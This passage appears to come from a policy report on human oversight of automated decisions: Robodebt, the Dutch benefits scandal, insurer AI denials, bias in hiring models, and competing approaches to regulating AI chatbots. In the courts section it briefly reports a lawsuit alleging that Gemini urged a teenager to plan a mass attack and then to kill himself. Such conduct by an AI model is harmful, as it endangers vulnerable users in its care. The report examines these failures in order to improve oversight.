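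Researchers could not observe what jailed defendants would have done if released, so they estimated it by comparing lenient and strict judges who had similar defendants. Their estimates of the benefits are also for an algorithm that decides by itself. The benefits were much smaller once real judges received risk scores and could override them.

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida. Among people who did not reoffend, the software had labelled 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. Its maker, Northpointe, answered that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for either race. Both were roughly right. If $p$ is the share of a group that reoffends, $V$ the share of high-risk labels that prove correct and $T$ the share of reoffenders whom the software labels high risk, the share of non-reoffenders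 it wrongly labels is

$$F = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-V}{V}\cdot T.$$

Suppose that in each of two groups, 60% of the defendants a risk score flags as likely to reoffend do so, and the score flags 65% of those who reoffend. If half of the first group and 40% of the second reoffend, the score wrongly flags 43% of the first group's non-reoffenders and 29% of the second's. No imperfect score can equalise all three rates when the groups reoffend at different rates. A reviewer looking at one defendant can't resolve that conflict, because someone has to choose which rates to equalise across the whole system.

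In 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid tested whether COMPAS predicted reoffending better than ordinary people. Online volunteers made their predictions from short descriptions of defendants. They were right about 62% of the time individually and 67% when the researchers pooled their answers, against 65% for COMPAS. A formula using only age and number of previous convictions did about as well as COMPAS. The volunteers learned after each answer whether they were right, an advantage that judges lack. When Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues removed this feedback in 2020, the algorithms generally did better than the people.

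Recent work has moved to language models that read résumés. *FAIRE* (2025) varied racial and gender cues in résumés, had models score them singly and rank them in batches of five, and found noticeable differences in the scores. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) cites an earlier audit in which models preferred résumés with white-associated names in 85% of tests, but concludes that bias depends on the system and setting. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) warns that adding a human does not reliably remove bias.

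How people compare with models is less clear. Wilson's volunteers showed no significant racial preference without AI, but they knew they were in a study. In a 2004 field experiment, American employers who received fictitious résumés called back applicants with white-sounding names 50% more often than those with Black-sounding names. An employer who wants to know whether a model would be fairer than its recruiters has to test both on the same applications.

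### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme based automated decisions on a faulty rule. The welfare agency had long compared the earnings that benefit recipients reported with their tax records. When the figures disagreed, officials could investigate, for instance by asking employers for pay records. From 2016, software did most of this work. It divided the annual income in a person's tax records evenly across 26 fortnights and treated the result as the person's earnings in each one.

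A woman might have earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and lived on benefits for the other half. The software would average her annual income of A$26,000 and assume she had earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when she truthfully reported no income. It would then calculate that the state had overpaid her. She would have to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips several years old. If she didn't reply, the agency could raise the debt from the average alone.

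A careful reviewer who accepted the averaging would have confirmed the debt, because the arithmetic was correct. The people who questioned the method had no power to stop it. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that this averaging was probably unlawful without new legislation. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that an average did not prove a debt. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, and they were not binding in other cases. The government chose not to appeal and went on issuing debts. Without an appeal, the question stayed out of the courts.

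The Australian government conceded that its automated debt scheme, Robodebt, was unlawful only in November 2019, when Deanna Amato challenged her debt in the Federal Court. By then it had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. A royal commission described the scheme in 2023 as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". In 2025 the government agreed to pay victims A$475 million on top of an earlier settlement.

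### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority paid parents an advance towards childcare costs and looked for fraud afterwards. From 2013 it used a model that gave each application a risk score, based partly on whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. An official reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand. According to Amnesty International's 2021 investigation, the official received no explanation of why a particular parent's application had scored highly.

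The official therefore began with a suspicion and could not test whether it was reasonable. The authority also interpreted the law to mean that a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution could cost a family the whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. It refused payment plans to many parents whose errors it labelled deliberate or grossly negligent. Families lost homes and jobs, and some lost custody of their children.

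Many parents appealed, but the country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing interpretation until October 2019, so judges confirmed the decisions too. Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the authority, had warned in 2017 that it had acted wrongly towards a group of parents and should compensate them, but her superiors did not act on her advice. A parliamentary inquiry called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month. The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

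Australia and the Netherlands both had officials, appeals and judges. In Australia, correct rulings affected only the individual case, and in the Netherlands, judges applied the harsh rule. More reviewers at the lowest level would have changed little. An agency that had to publish every appeal it lost and every internal legal warning might have stopped years earlier.

### Insurers and automated denials

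American courts are examining whether doctors really make the decision when insurers deny care. The best-known case concerns nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing facility. According to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026), UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for the rehabilitation of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old with a broken leg and ankle, after about 19 days. Wendell Potter is a former insurance executive who now criticises the industry. Lokken's family sued in 2023 and alleges that the company used the prediction in place of doctors' judgement.

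UnitedHealth denies this. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes about 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, who may approve care but not refuse it. Only the company's roughly 122 medical directors, all doctors, can refuse care, and the company says they apply Medicare's criteria without relying on nH Predict. It acknowledges that coordinators use the tool to help decide when to review a patient's stay. The prediction could therefore affect how soon a doctor considers ending coverage, even if no doctor sees it.

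The reviewers' incentives may matter more than their qualifications. Potter cites internal documents that set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length, with possible discipline for staff who missed it. If that is accurate, employees risked their jobs by disagreeing with the software. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires the company to hand over records on how it evaluated and paid these employees, and on its internal AI Review Board, but not the source code. According to a Senate report cited in the order, the company's denial rate for such care more than doubled after it began using nH Predict and the firm behind it.

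The families' surviving claims rest on contract, because the insurer promised in its documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. A win would enforce that promise without setting a general standard for review. Elkins (2026) set a trial-ready date of December 2027 in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*. In September she extended one deadline and asked the parties to propose new dates for others (*Scheduling Order*, 2026).

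Cigna faces a suit over a system called PxDx. Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, according to a ProPublica report summarised in InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. Nobody can read a medical file in that time. Cigna called the report misleading, and Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that a judge dismissed the claims for denied benefits in March 2025, with permission to amend them, but let part of the case continue. The parties were still gathering evidence in August 2026, according to their *Joint Stipulation* (2026).

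The complaint about nH Predict alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed their denials and that about 90% of those appeals succeeded. Critics often cite the 90% as the tool's error rate, but it covers only the denials that were appealed. By the complaint's figures, at least 0.18% of all denials were reversed, and we can't tell how many of the rest were wrong. Potter gives more useful figures for all private Medicare plans in 2023. The plans issued 3.2 million denials, about 12% of which led to an appeal, and more than 80% of the appeals succeeded, so insurers reversed roughly one denial in ten.

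The true error rate could be much higher, since many patients are too ill to appeal, or not much higher, if people appeal mainly when they have a strong case. Some reversals also follow new paperwork that the first reviewer never had. A regulator could estimate the error rate better by having independent doctors re-examine a random sample of denials that nobody appealed. The high success rate of appeals does show that a second review can change the result when the patient's own doctor supplies the evidence.

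### What makes review work

A reviewer needs information that did not come from the software, such as the maintenance record for the warehouse worker's scanner. Forming a view before seeing the score also helps. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in which deciding first reduced over-reliance on AI. Explanations helped when checking the AI's answer was easier than doing the task alone, but in other cases they made people trust the AI more.

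In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants made an identification before seeing the AI's advice. Members of the public then switched to a wrong answer in 9.0% of cases, and cadets at the US Military Academy in 3.9%. These rates are far lower than the radiologists' error rates, though the tasks were very different. The cadets may have done better because of their training or because of the qualities that got them into the academy.

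Reviewers who have only seconds for each decision need more time, but more time may not be enough. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, finds earlier evidence on time pressure inconsistent. The effort needed to correct an error also seems to matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work. A manager who can approve a dismissal with one click but has to write a page to stop it will probably approve too many. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) recommends making disagreement easy and maintaining the expertise reviewers need to disagree sensibly.

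A reviewer's formal authority to overrule the software has little effect if their bonus depends on agreeing with it. Employers should therefore not set targets for agreement, and someone outside the department should handle complaints from reviewers who feel pressured to approve.

The most direct way to check reviewers is to plant errors. Airports do this by inserting images of weapons into screeners' X-ray pictures. An employer could mix 100 files with known errors into the ordinary caseload. If a team caught 40, its true detection rate would probably lie between 30% and 50%. The employer would also need to include files with correct decisions, to measure how often reviewers wrongly overturn them. If reviewers overturned 20 of 1,000, the true rate of wrongful reversals would probably be between 1% and 3%. Someone has to remove the planted cases before anybody acts on them, so that they don't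 lead to real dismissals. Planting also makes errors less rare, which should help reviewers stay alert.

Publishing overturn rates would expose a reviewer who never disagrees with the automated decision, but the rate alone can mislead. The reviewer in the first example overturned 390 decisions, 200 of them rightly. A reviewer who caught 80% of the errors and never overturned a sound decision would have overturned 400. Their overturn rates are almost the same, 3.9% and 4.0%, but the first reviewer leaves 490 wrong decisions, including 190 that were right before review, while the second leaves 100.

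### Data that would settle the dispute

Human review affects accuracy only in the cases where the reviewer changes the software's decision. An independent panel could re-examine those cases without knowing which decision was the software's and which the reviewer's. With 390 changed cases, the panel could estimate the share of reversals that were correct to within about five percentage points. If clearly more than half were correct, review would be reducing errors. The panel would need to gather its own evidence, such as the scanner's maintenance record, or it would miss what the reviewer missed.

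Rechecking a random sample of the decisions that reviewers left unchanged would show how many errors they missed. Regulators could require both checks from any employer, insurer or agency that relies on human review to comply with the law, and could publish the results by type of decision.

Comparing review with other arrangements would require a randomised trial. An agency could randomly assign cases to staff who see the software's recommendation at once, staff who see it only after making their own decision, and staff who never see it. The trial would need about 6,700 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 5% to 4%, and the panel would have to judge every case. That would be expensive, but a large benefits agency or insurer handles that many cases in a few days. It could start with low-stakes decisions and pay for the panel with a small part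 of the savings from automation.

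## Who should write the rules

Somebody has to decide whether employers must test their reviewers, how often a chatbot may fail to recognize that a teenager is suicidal, and how lawyers must verify citations. Professional bodies, courts, state legislatures, the federal government and AI companies already make such rules.

A good rule-maker understands the work and the technology. It is independent of anyone who stands to profit, acts before the products change, and can punish those who break the rules. It also listens to the people affected, including teenagers, who can't vote. The table gives rough ratings.

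| | Knows the work | Knows the technology | Independence | Speed | Power to enforce | Voice for those affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional bodies | Strong | Weak | Weak where members' income is at stake | Moderate | Over members only | Weak |
| Courts | Strong on law, weak elsewhere | Weak | Strong | Slow on products, faster on filings | Strong, but mostly case by case | Only for those who sue |
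| State legislatures | Moderate | Weak | Moderate | Fairly fast | Strong within the state | Fairly strong |
| Federal government | Strong in some agencies | Moderate | Varies with the administration | Slow | Strongest | Moderate |
| AI companies | Moderate, through hired experts | Strong | Weak | Fastest | Over their own products | Mostly for customers |

### Professional bodies and their self-interest

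Members of a profession know what competent work looks like. Common Sense Media needed three psychiatrists to decide which of its test prompts called for a crisis referral, a judgment engineers could not have made. But professionals also earn more when the law keeps competitors out.

A 2015 White House review found that stricter licensing raised prices in 9 of 11 studies and improved quality in only 2 of 12. Quality is harder to measure than price, so the studies may have missed some benefits. Many also compared strict licensing with looser licensing, which doesn't show what would happen if anyone could treat a suicidal child. The economist Mark Anderson and colleagues found that deaths among mothers fell by roughly 7% when American states first began to license midwives in the early twentieth century. Licensing may do the most good where mistakes can be fatal and clients can't judge the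 help they are getting, which is more true of crisis counselling than of filling in a court's standard eviction form.

The Supreme Court addressed the conflict of interest in 2015. North Carolina's dental board, made up mostly of practising dentists, had ordered non-dentists to stop whitening teeth. The Court held that a board controlled by members of the profession it regulates is exempt from antitrust law only if the state actively supervises it. A board of practising therapists that ordered a chatbot company out of the state could face a similar antitrust challenge.

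Therapists can reply that they have waiting lists, so a chatbot takes few clients from them. That is a fair answer today, but it would be weaker if insurers began paying for chatbots instead of therapy. Professions also adopt rules that cost their members money. The American Bar Association, for example, told lawyers they may not bill for the hours AI saves them.

A larger problem is that professional bodies have little power over developers. A state bar can discipline a lawyer who files material that ChatGPT made up, but not OpenAI. It can ask a court to stop a company from practising law without a licence, though that is an imprecise way to improve a product.

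### Courts

Judges have the most control over their own proceedings. They decide what lawyers must verify, and in most states the highest court also decides who may practise law. Florida's Supreme Court could therefore require verified citations without waiting for the legislature.

Judges influence products mainly through lawsuits. Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026) suggested in March that rulings could set de facto standards before Congress passes any. The article mentions a father's suit against Google, which alleges that Gemini urged his son first to prepare an attack meant to kill many people and then to take his own life. Judges are more independent of AI companies than legislators who need campaign money, and they can order a company to hand over internal documents.

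But a court hears only the disputes people bring, and a settlement like the one in the Garcia case leaves no ruling for other companies to follow. A judge also has no staff to retest a chatbot after each update, although she can order a losing company to pay for monitoring.

### The executive order against state AI laws

State legislators have acted sooner than Congress. Chatlani, in *AI therapy chatbots draw new oversight as suicides raise alarm*, reports that the psychiatrist John Shumate and colleagues reviewed state bills from January 2022 to May 2025 and found 143 related to AI and mental health. Eleven states had enacted 20 laws that directly addressed the subject. Michelle Maldonado, a Virginia legislator, told Chatlani that because federal lawmakers were slow, "we have had no choice but to fill in that gap".

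On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), against many of these state laws. An executive order can't repeal a state law. Pre-emption, the displacement of state law by federal law, requires an act of Congress or a rule from an agency that Congress has empowered. The order therefore relies on lawsuits and federal funding. It directs the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and the commerce secretary to list the "onerous" ones. States with laws on that list are to lose access to some federal broadband money. Agencies must also consider whether to withhold other grants from states that won't promise to stop enforcing such laws.

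Trump also asked his advisers to draft a bill that would pre-empt conflicting state laws but exempt lawful state rules on child safety. If Congress passed such a bill, the 15-year-old would keep California's protections for children, while the warehouse worker could lose the rule that a human must corroborate her dismissal. The exemption applies only to the bill, so the order does not stop the task force from challenging a child-safety law in court.

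Some Republicans objected too. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, who had proposed banning AI from licensed therapy, wrote in November 2025 that stopping people from governing these technologies through their states would be "federal government overreach".

### xAI's suit against Colorado

xAI sued Colorado on 9 April 2026 to block the state's 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination before it took effect. The company made six constitutional claims, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*. It argued that developing a model is an "expressive act" protected by the First Amendment, and that the law would force it to change its training data and instructions to suit the state's views.

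Two weeks later, the Justice Department moved to join the case on xAI's side. It had never before intervened in a challenge to a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The Justice Department (2026) argued that Colorado was violating the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between groups such as races and sexes, and by exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity. The first argument could apply well beyond Colorado, because federal employment law also covers unintentional exclusion, as Derek Mobley's case against Workday shows.

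No judge has ruled on these arguments. On 27 April the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) paused the case, and HR Dive (2026) reports that a magistrate judge suspended enforcement of the law. In May Colorado replaced the law with a narrower one that drops the duty xAI and the Justice Department had mainly attacked. People can still bring discrimination claims under older statutes. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that the new law divides liability between developers and users of the software according to fault.

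The court's order gives xAI 28 days to seek an injunction once Colorado adopts its final rules. The attorney general scheduled a hearing on the proposed rules for 26 October (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). He must adopt the final rules by 1 January 2027, so xAI would probably have to file by the end of that month. Its case is now harder because requiring an employer to tell a rejected applicant about the software's role doesn't dictate what the software produces. xAI could still argue that the state is compelling companies to speak.

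A second suit shows that a state law can take effect while a company challenges it. In July xAI sued Minnesota over its ban on software that makes fake nude images of people. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Justice Department supported the company in this case too. In September the judge refused to suspend the ban, mainly because xAI had waited about three months after the law passed to sue, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI has appealed.

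### Patchwork or experiment

The best argument for a single national standard is that fifty sets of rules are expensive to follow, especially for start-ups. A company that offers a mental health app nationwide must find out what each state allows, and the research costs about as much for a firm with five employees as for OpenAI. At $20,000 a state, the research would cost $1 million before the firm changed anything in its app. The firm could instead follow the strictest state's rules everywhere, but then legislators in Illinois would decide what people in Utah may use.

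Trump's order adds that some state laws improperly regulate business beyond the state's borders. That argument became harder to win in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California law against selling pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, even though most of the farms were in other states. Companies can also vary a product by state, as the makers of Ash did when they withdrew it from Illinois.

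Supporters of state laws reply that nobody yet knows which rules work. Illinois bans AI therapy, Utah protects companies that meet certain conditions, and California will require audits of companion chatbots. A mistake in one state harms fewer people than a mistake by Congress, and other states can learn from it.

But they can learn only if someone compares the results, which is hard when states measure different things. Connecticut has started to collect one useful kind of data. According to Mills, since 1 October 2026 employers there have had to disclose whether AI played a part in mass layoffs, in the notices that federal law requires beforehand. Congress could make every chatbot company report the same figures, such as how many users in danger reached a person, and still leave the rules to the states. Companies would then have one reporting system, and researchers could compare Illinois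 with Utah.

### What Congress might pass

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a three-year moratorium in June 2026. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) says the draft would pre-empt state laws on AI development. Its reach would depend largely on how courts read "development". A law that makes an employer review a dismissal regulates how the employer uses AI, but a law that makes a company test its chatbot before release might count as regulating development.

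By September, Senate negotiators were discussing a broader deal. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that their draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws. Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media doubts that Congress would pass strong protections, and in Axios' *AI+ Government* he called weak federal rules that override state laws "a nonstarter".

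Congress could avoid that choice by setting a floor, as it does with the minimum wage, and letting states require more. This would give teenagers in states with no chatbot law some protection without weakening California's. Companies would still face different rules in states that went above the floor, so they have good reason to lobby for a federal limit on what states can require.

The GUARD Act is one of two bills that deal specifically with children. It would ban AI companions for minors and make every chatbot disclose that it is neither human nor a professional, according to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from the senator's office. It would also create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots solicit minors to harm themselves. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 22 to 0 on 30 April, despite what Hawley described in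 Fox News' *Hawley champions GUARD Act* as a "vociferous last-minute lobbying campaign by industry". Civil liberties groups and privacy advocates also object that its language is too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*.

The CHATBOT Act, from Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz, would instead make companies offer family accounts that let parents control how their children use chatbots. Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026) calls it an early test of whether Congress can write rules that survive First Amendment challenges, since judges have struck down many state laws on children's online safety. Neither bill is law yet, and the girl might gain little from either. A ban on companions may not cover her general-purpose chatbot, and family accounts would give more control to the parents she is hiding from.

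Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks this could bring a federal standard but won't end the patchwork.

Federal agencies can already do things that states find difficult. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven chatbot companies to explain how they protect children, without first having to prove that anyone had been hurt. The FDA has scientists who review clinical trials. But a president can change agencies' priorities quickly, and Trump's order makes American "dominance" in AI official policy. An agency following that policy may hesitate to take a popular product off the market.

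### What companies can do for themselves

On 29 September 2026, the day before Governor Newsom signed California's law on automated dismissals, AI executives met Trump at the White House and signed a voluntary accord. The signatories included the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president and Elon Musk. The companies promised to set up internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check them, and have a board committee review the auditor's reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord states that it "may make sense" to make these steps law later.

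*Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other". Rivals may report each other's failures, but they also share an interest in keeping the standards easy to meet. Large AI companies have kept only some of the voluntary commitments they made to the White House in 2023. Someone must decide what a company's controls should prevent before an auditor can check whether they work.

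Company rules can still do some things that statutes can't. OpenAI can change how ChatGPT answers a suicidal teenager in a day, for users in every country, after seeing a pattern in its data. It also has more freedom to control what the replies say, because the First Amendment restricts governments, not companies. A state that banned a chatbot from endorsing certain opinions could expect a lawsuit, but a company can train its model never to agree with a user who says nobody would miss them. Some of the most valuable safeguards for the girl may therefore have to come from the company.

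Voluntary rules probably also depend on the threat of compulsory ones. Semafor's *Uncommon bonds* suggests that some companies strengthened their protections for teenagers partly to ward off federal regulation. If Congress pre-empted state laws and put little in their place, companies would have less reason to keep those protections.

### Who drafts the bills

Companies also try to shape the laws that will bind them. Andrew Gounardes, a New York state senator, told Chatlani that AI companies were hiring lobbyists who know legislators and holding events near the Capitol. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* describes similar chatbot bills in six states. Under Hawaii's bill, a company must follow the disclosure rules for minors only if it has "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that a user is a minor. Arizona's bill limits those duties to minors who hold an account. Critics say this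 lets a company ignore strong signs that a user is a child. If the girl used a chatbot without logging in, Arizona's bill would not protect her.

Similar wording suggests that the bills have a common source, but it doesn't show who wrote them. The Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, has criticised the same provisions for different reasons, so the industry does not uniformly support them. Advocates write model laws too. The *People-First Chatbot Bill*, from the privacy organisation EPIC, treats chatbots as products whose makers are liable for the harm they cause. State legislators often have few staff and need outside help with drafting. Legislatures could require sponsors to publish any draft they received and name its author, so that opponents could see which exemptions a company had asked for.

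Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* supports a federal law that would set guidelines for how AI interacts with minors, ban gamified rewards, and require both notices that chatbots are not sentient and "pause-and-direct" protocols for questions about self-harm. The law would make some safeguards compulsory for Google's competitors as well. However, a protocol that directs a teenager to help does less for her than connecting her to a person.

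Google proposes an industry-based regulator for the most advanced models, overseen by a federal agency. In *Scaling Laws* (Frazier and Walker, 2026), Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, compares it to FINRA, the body through which the American securities industry regulates stockbrokers. Existing law would govern less capable systems already in wide use. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* objects that Google is helping to define which harms count as AI problems. The new regulator would concentrate on dangers to national security and public safety, so the girl, the tenant and the warehouse worker would mostly have to rely on existing law, which has gaps.

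### How Britain and China divide the task

Britain has asked existing regulators to handle AI in their own fields instead of creating one AI regulator. It also reserves less work for licensed professionals than American states do. Anyone in Britain may call themselves a counsellor. In England and Wales, only authorised people may conduct litigation for someone else, but anyone may give legal advice, so a chatbot that explained the tenant's rights would not be practising law illegally.

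Parliament reduced the legal professions' conflict of interest in 2007 by separating the bodies that regulate lawyers from those that lobby for them. A board with a majority of non-lawyers oversees the regulators. The Solicitors Regulation Authority approved Garfield under this system. American states could copy this separation without giving up lawyers' expertise.

Britain's approach works less well when a product doesn't fit an existing regulator's field. The Online Safety Act lets the communications regulator, Ofcom, fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide revenue, but Parliament wrote it mainly for search engines and services where users share content. A private conversation with a chatbot could fall outside the Act, and in February 2026 ministers said they would close the gap.

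In China, a central regulator can write detailed rules for chatbots quickly. In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration published draft rules for AI systems that imitate human personalities. If a user threatened suicide, the company would have to hand the conversation to a person and contact a guardian or emergency contact. This is closer to a counsellor's handover than anything in California's law. But the same agency censors political speech, and users have little power to challenge its decisions. A teenager who is afraid of her father would need an exception to the rule on contacting guardians, but she could not turn to an independent court or an elected opposition for help in getting one.

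### Dividing the work

No single body does well on all six counts, so one solution is to give each the part it does best. For crisis referral, a legislature would require every chatbot open to teenagers to meet a standard. It would also set the penalties and give injured families a right to sue. Clinicians and crisis-line staff would define what counts as a failure. They would work with young people who have been suicidal, because parents usually speak for teenagers at hearings and may not share the teenagers' view of privacy. A technical body independent of the developers would turn those definitions into secret tests and rerun the tests after major updates. Each company would choose how to pass, and courts would handle harm the tests missed.

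The tenant's chatbot could go through a similar process, with legal aid lawyers and tenants defining an acceptable answer to an eviction complaint. The process would be harder to apply to the warehouse worker's case, because dismissing people is not a profession with a body that defines competent work. Unions and employers would have to negotiate a standard for review, and a labour agency would have to decide where they couldn't agree.

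The strongest objection is that these tasks can't really be separated, because technical choices involve moral ones. Suppose 1,500 teenagers are at acute risk. A strict setting on the detector finds 1,200 of them and raises 1,000 false alarms, while a looser setting finds 1,350 and raises 10,000. The looser setting finds 150 more teenagers but raises 9,000 more false alarms, or 60 for each additional teenager found. Psychiatrists can estimate what a missed crisis or a false alarm does to a family, and engineers can measure how often each happens, but neither group's expertise can determine whether 60 false alarms are too many for each additional teenager found.

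If the law doesn't specify who decides, an engineer may settle the question by choosing a default. After a death, the legislature could blame the testers, the testers could blame the clinicians' definitions, and the company could point out that it had passed the tests. In the Dutch benefits scandal, officials, appeal bodies and judges all had a part, and for years none of them stopped it.

A legislature could reduce that risk by making one agency responsible for the result. The agency would choose the acceptable trade-off, publish its reasons and have the power to suspend a product. It would need protection from political pressure, because its officials would have to defend the published number of distressed teenagers whom a product missed, including to those teenagers' parents.
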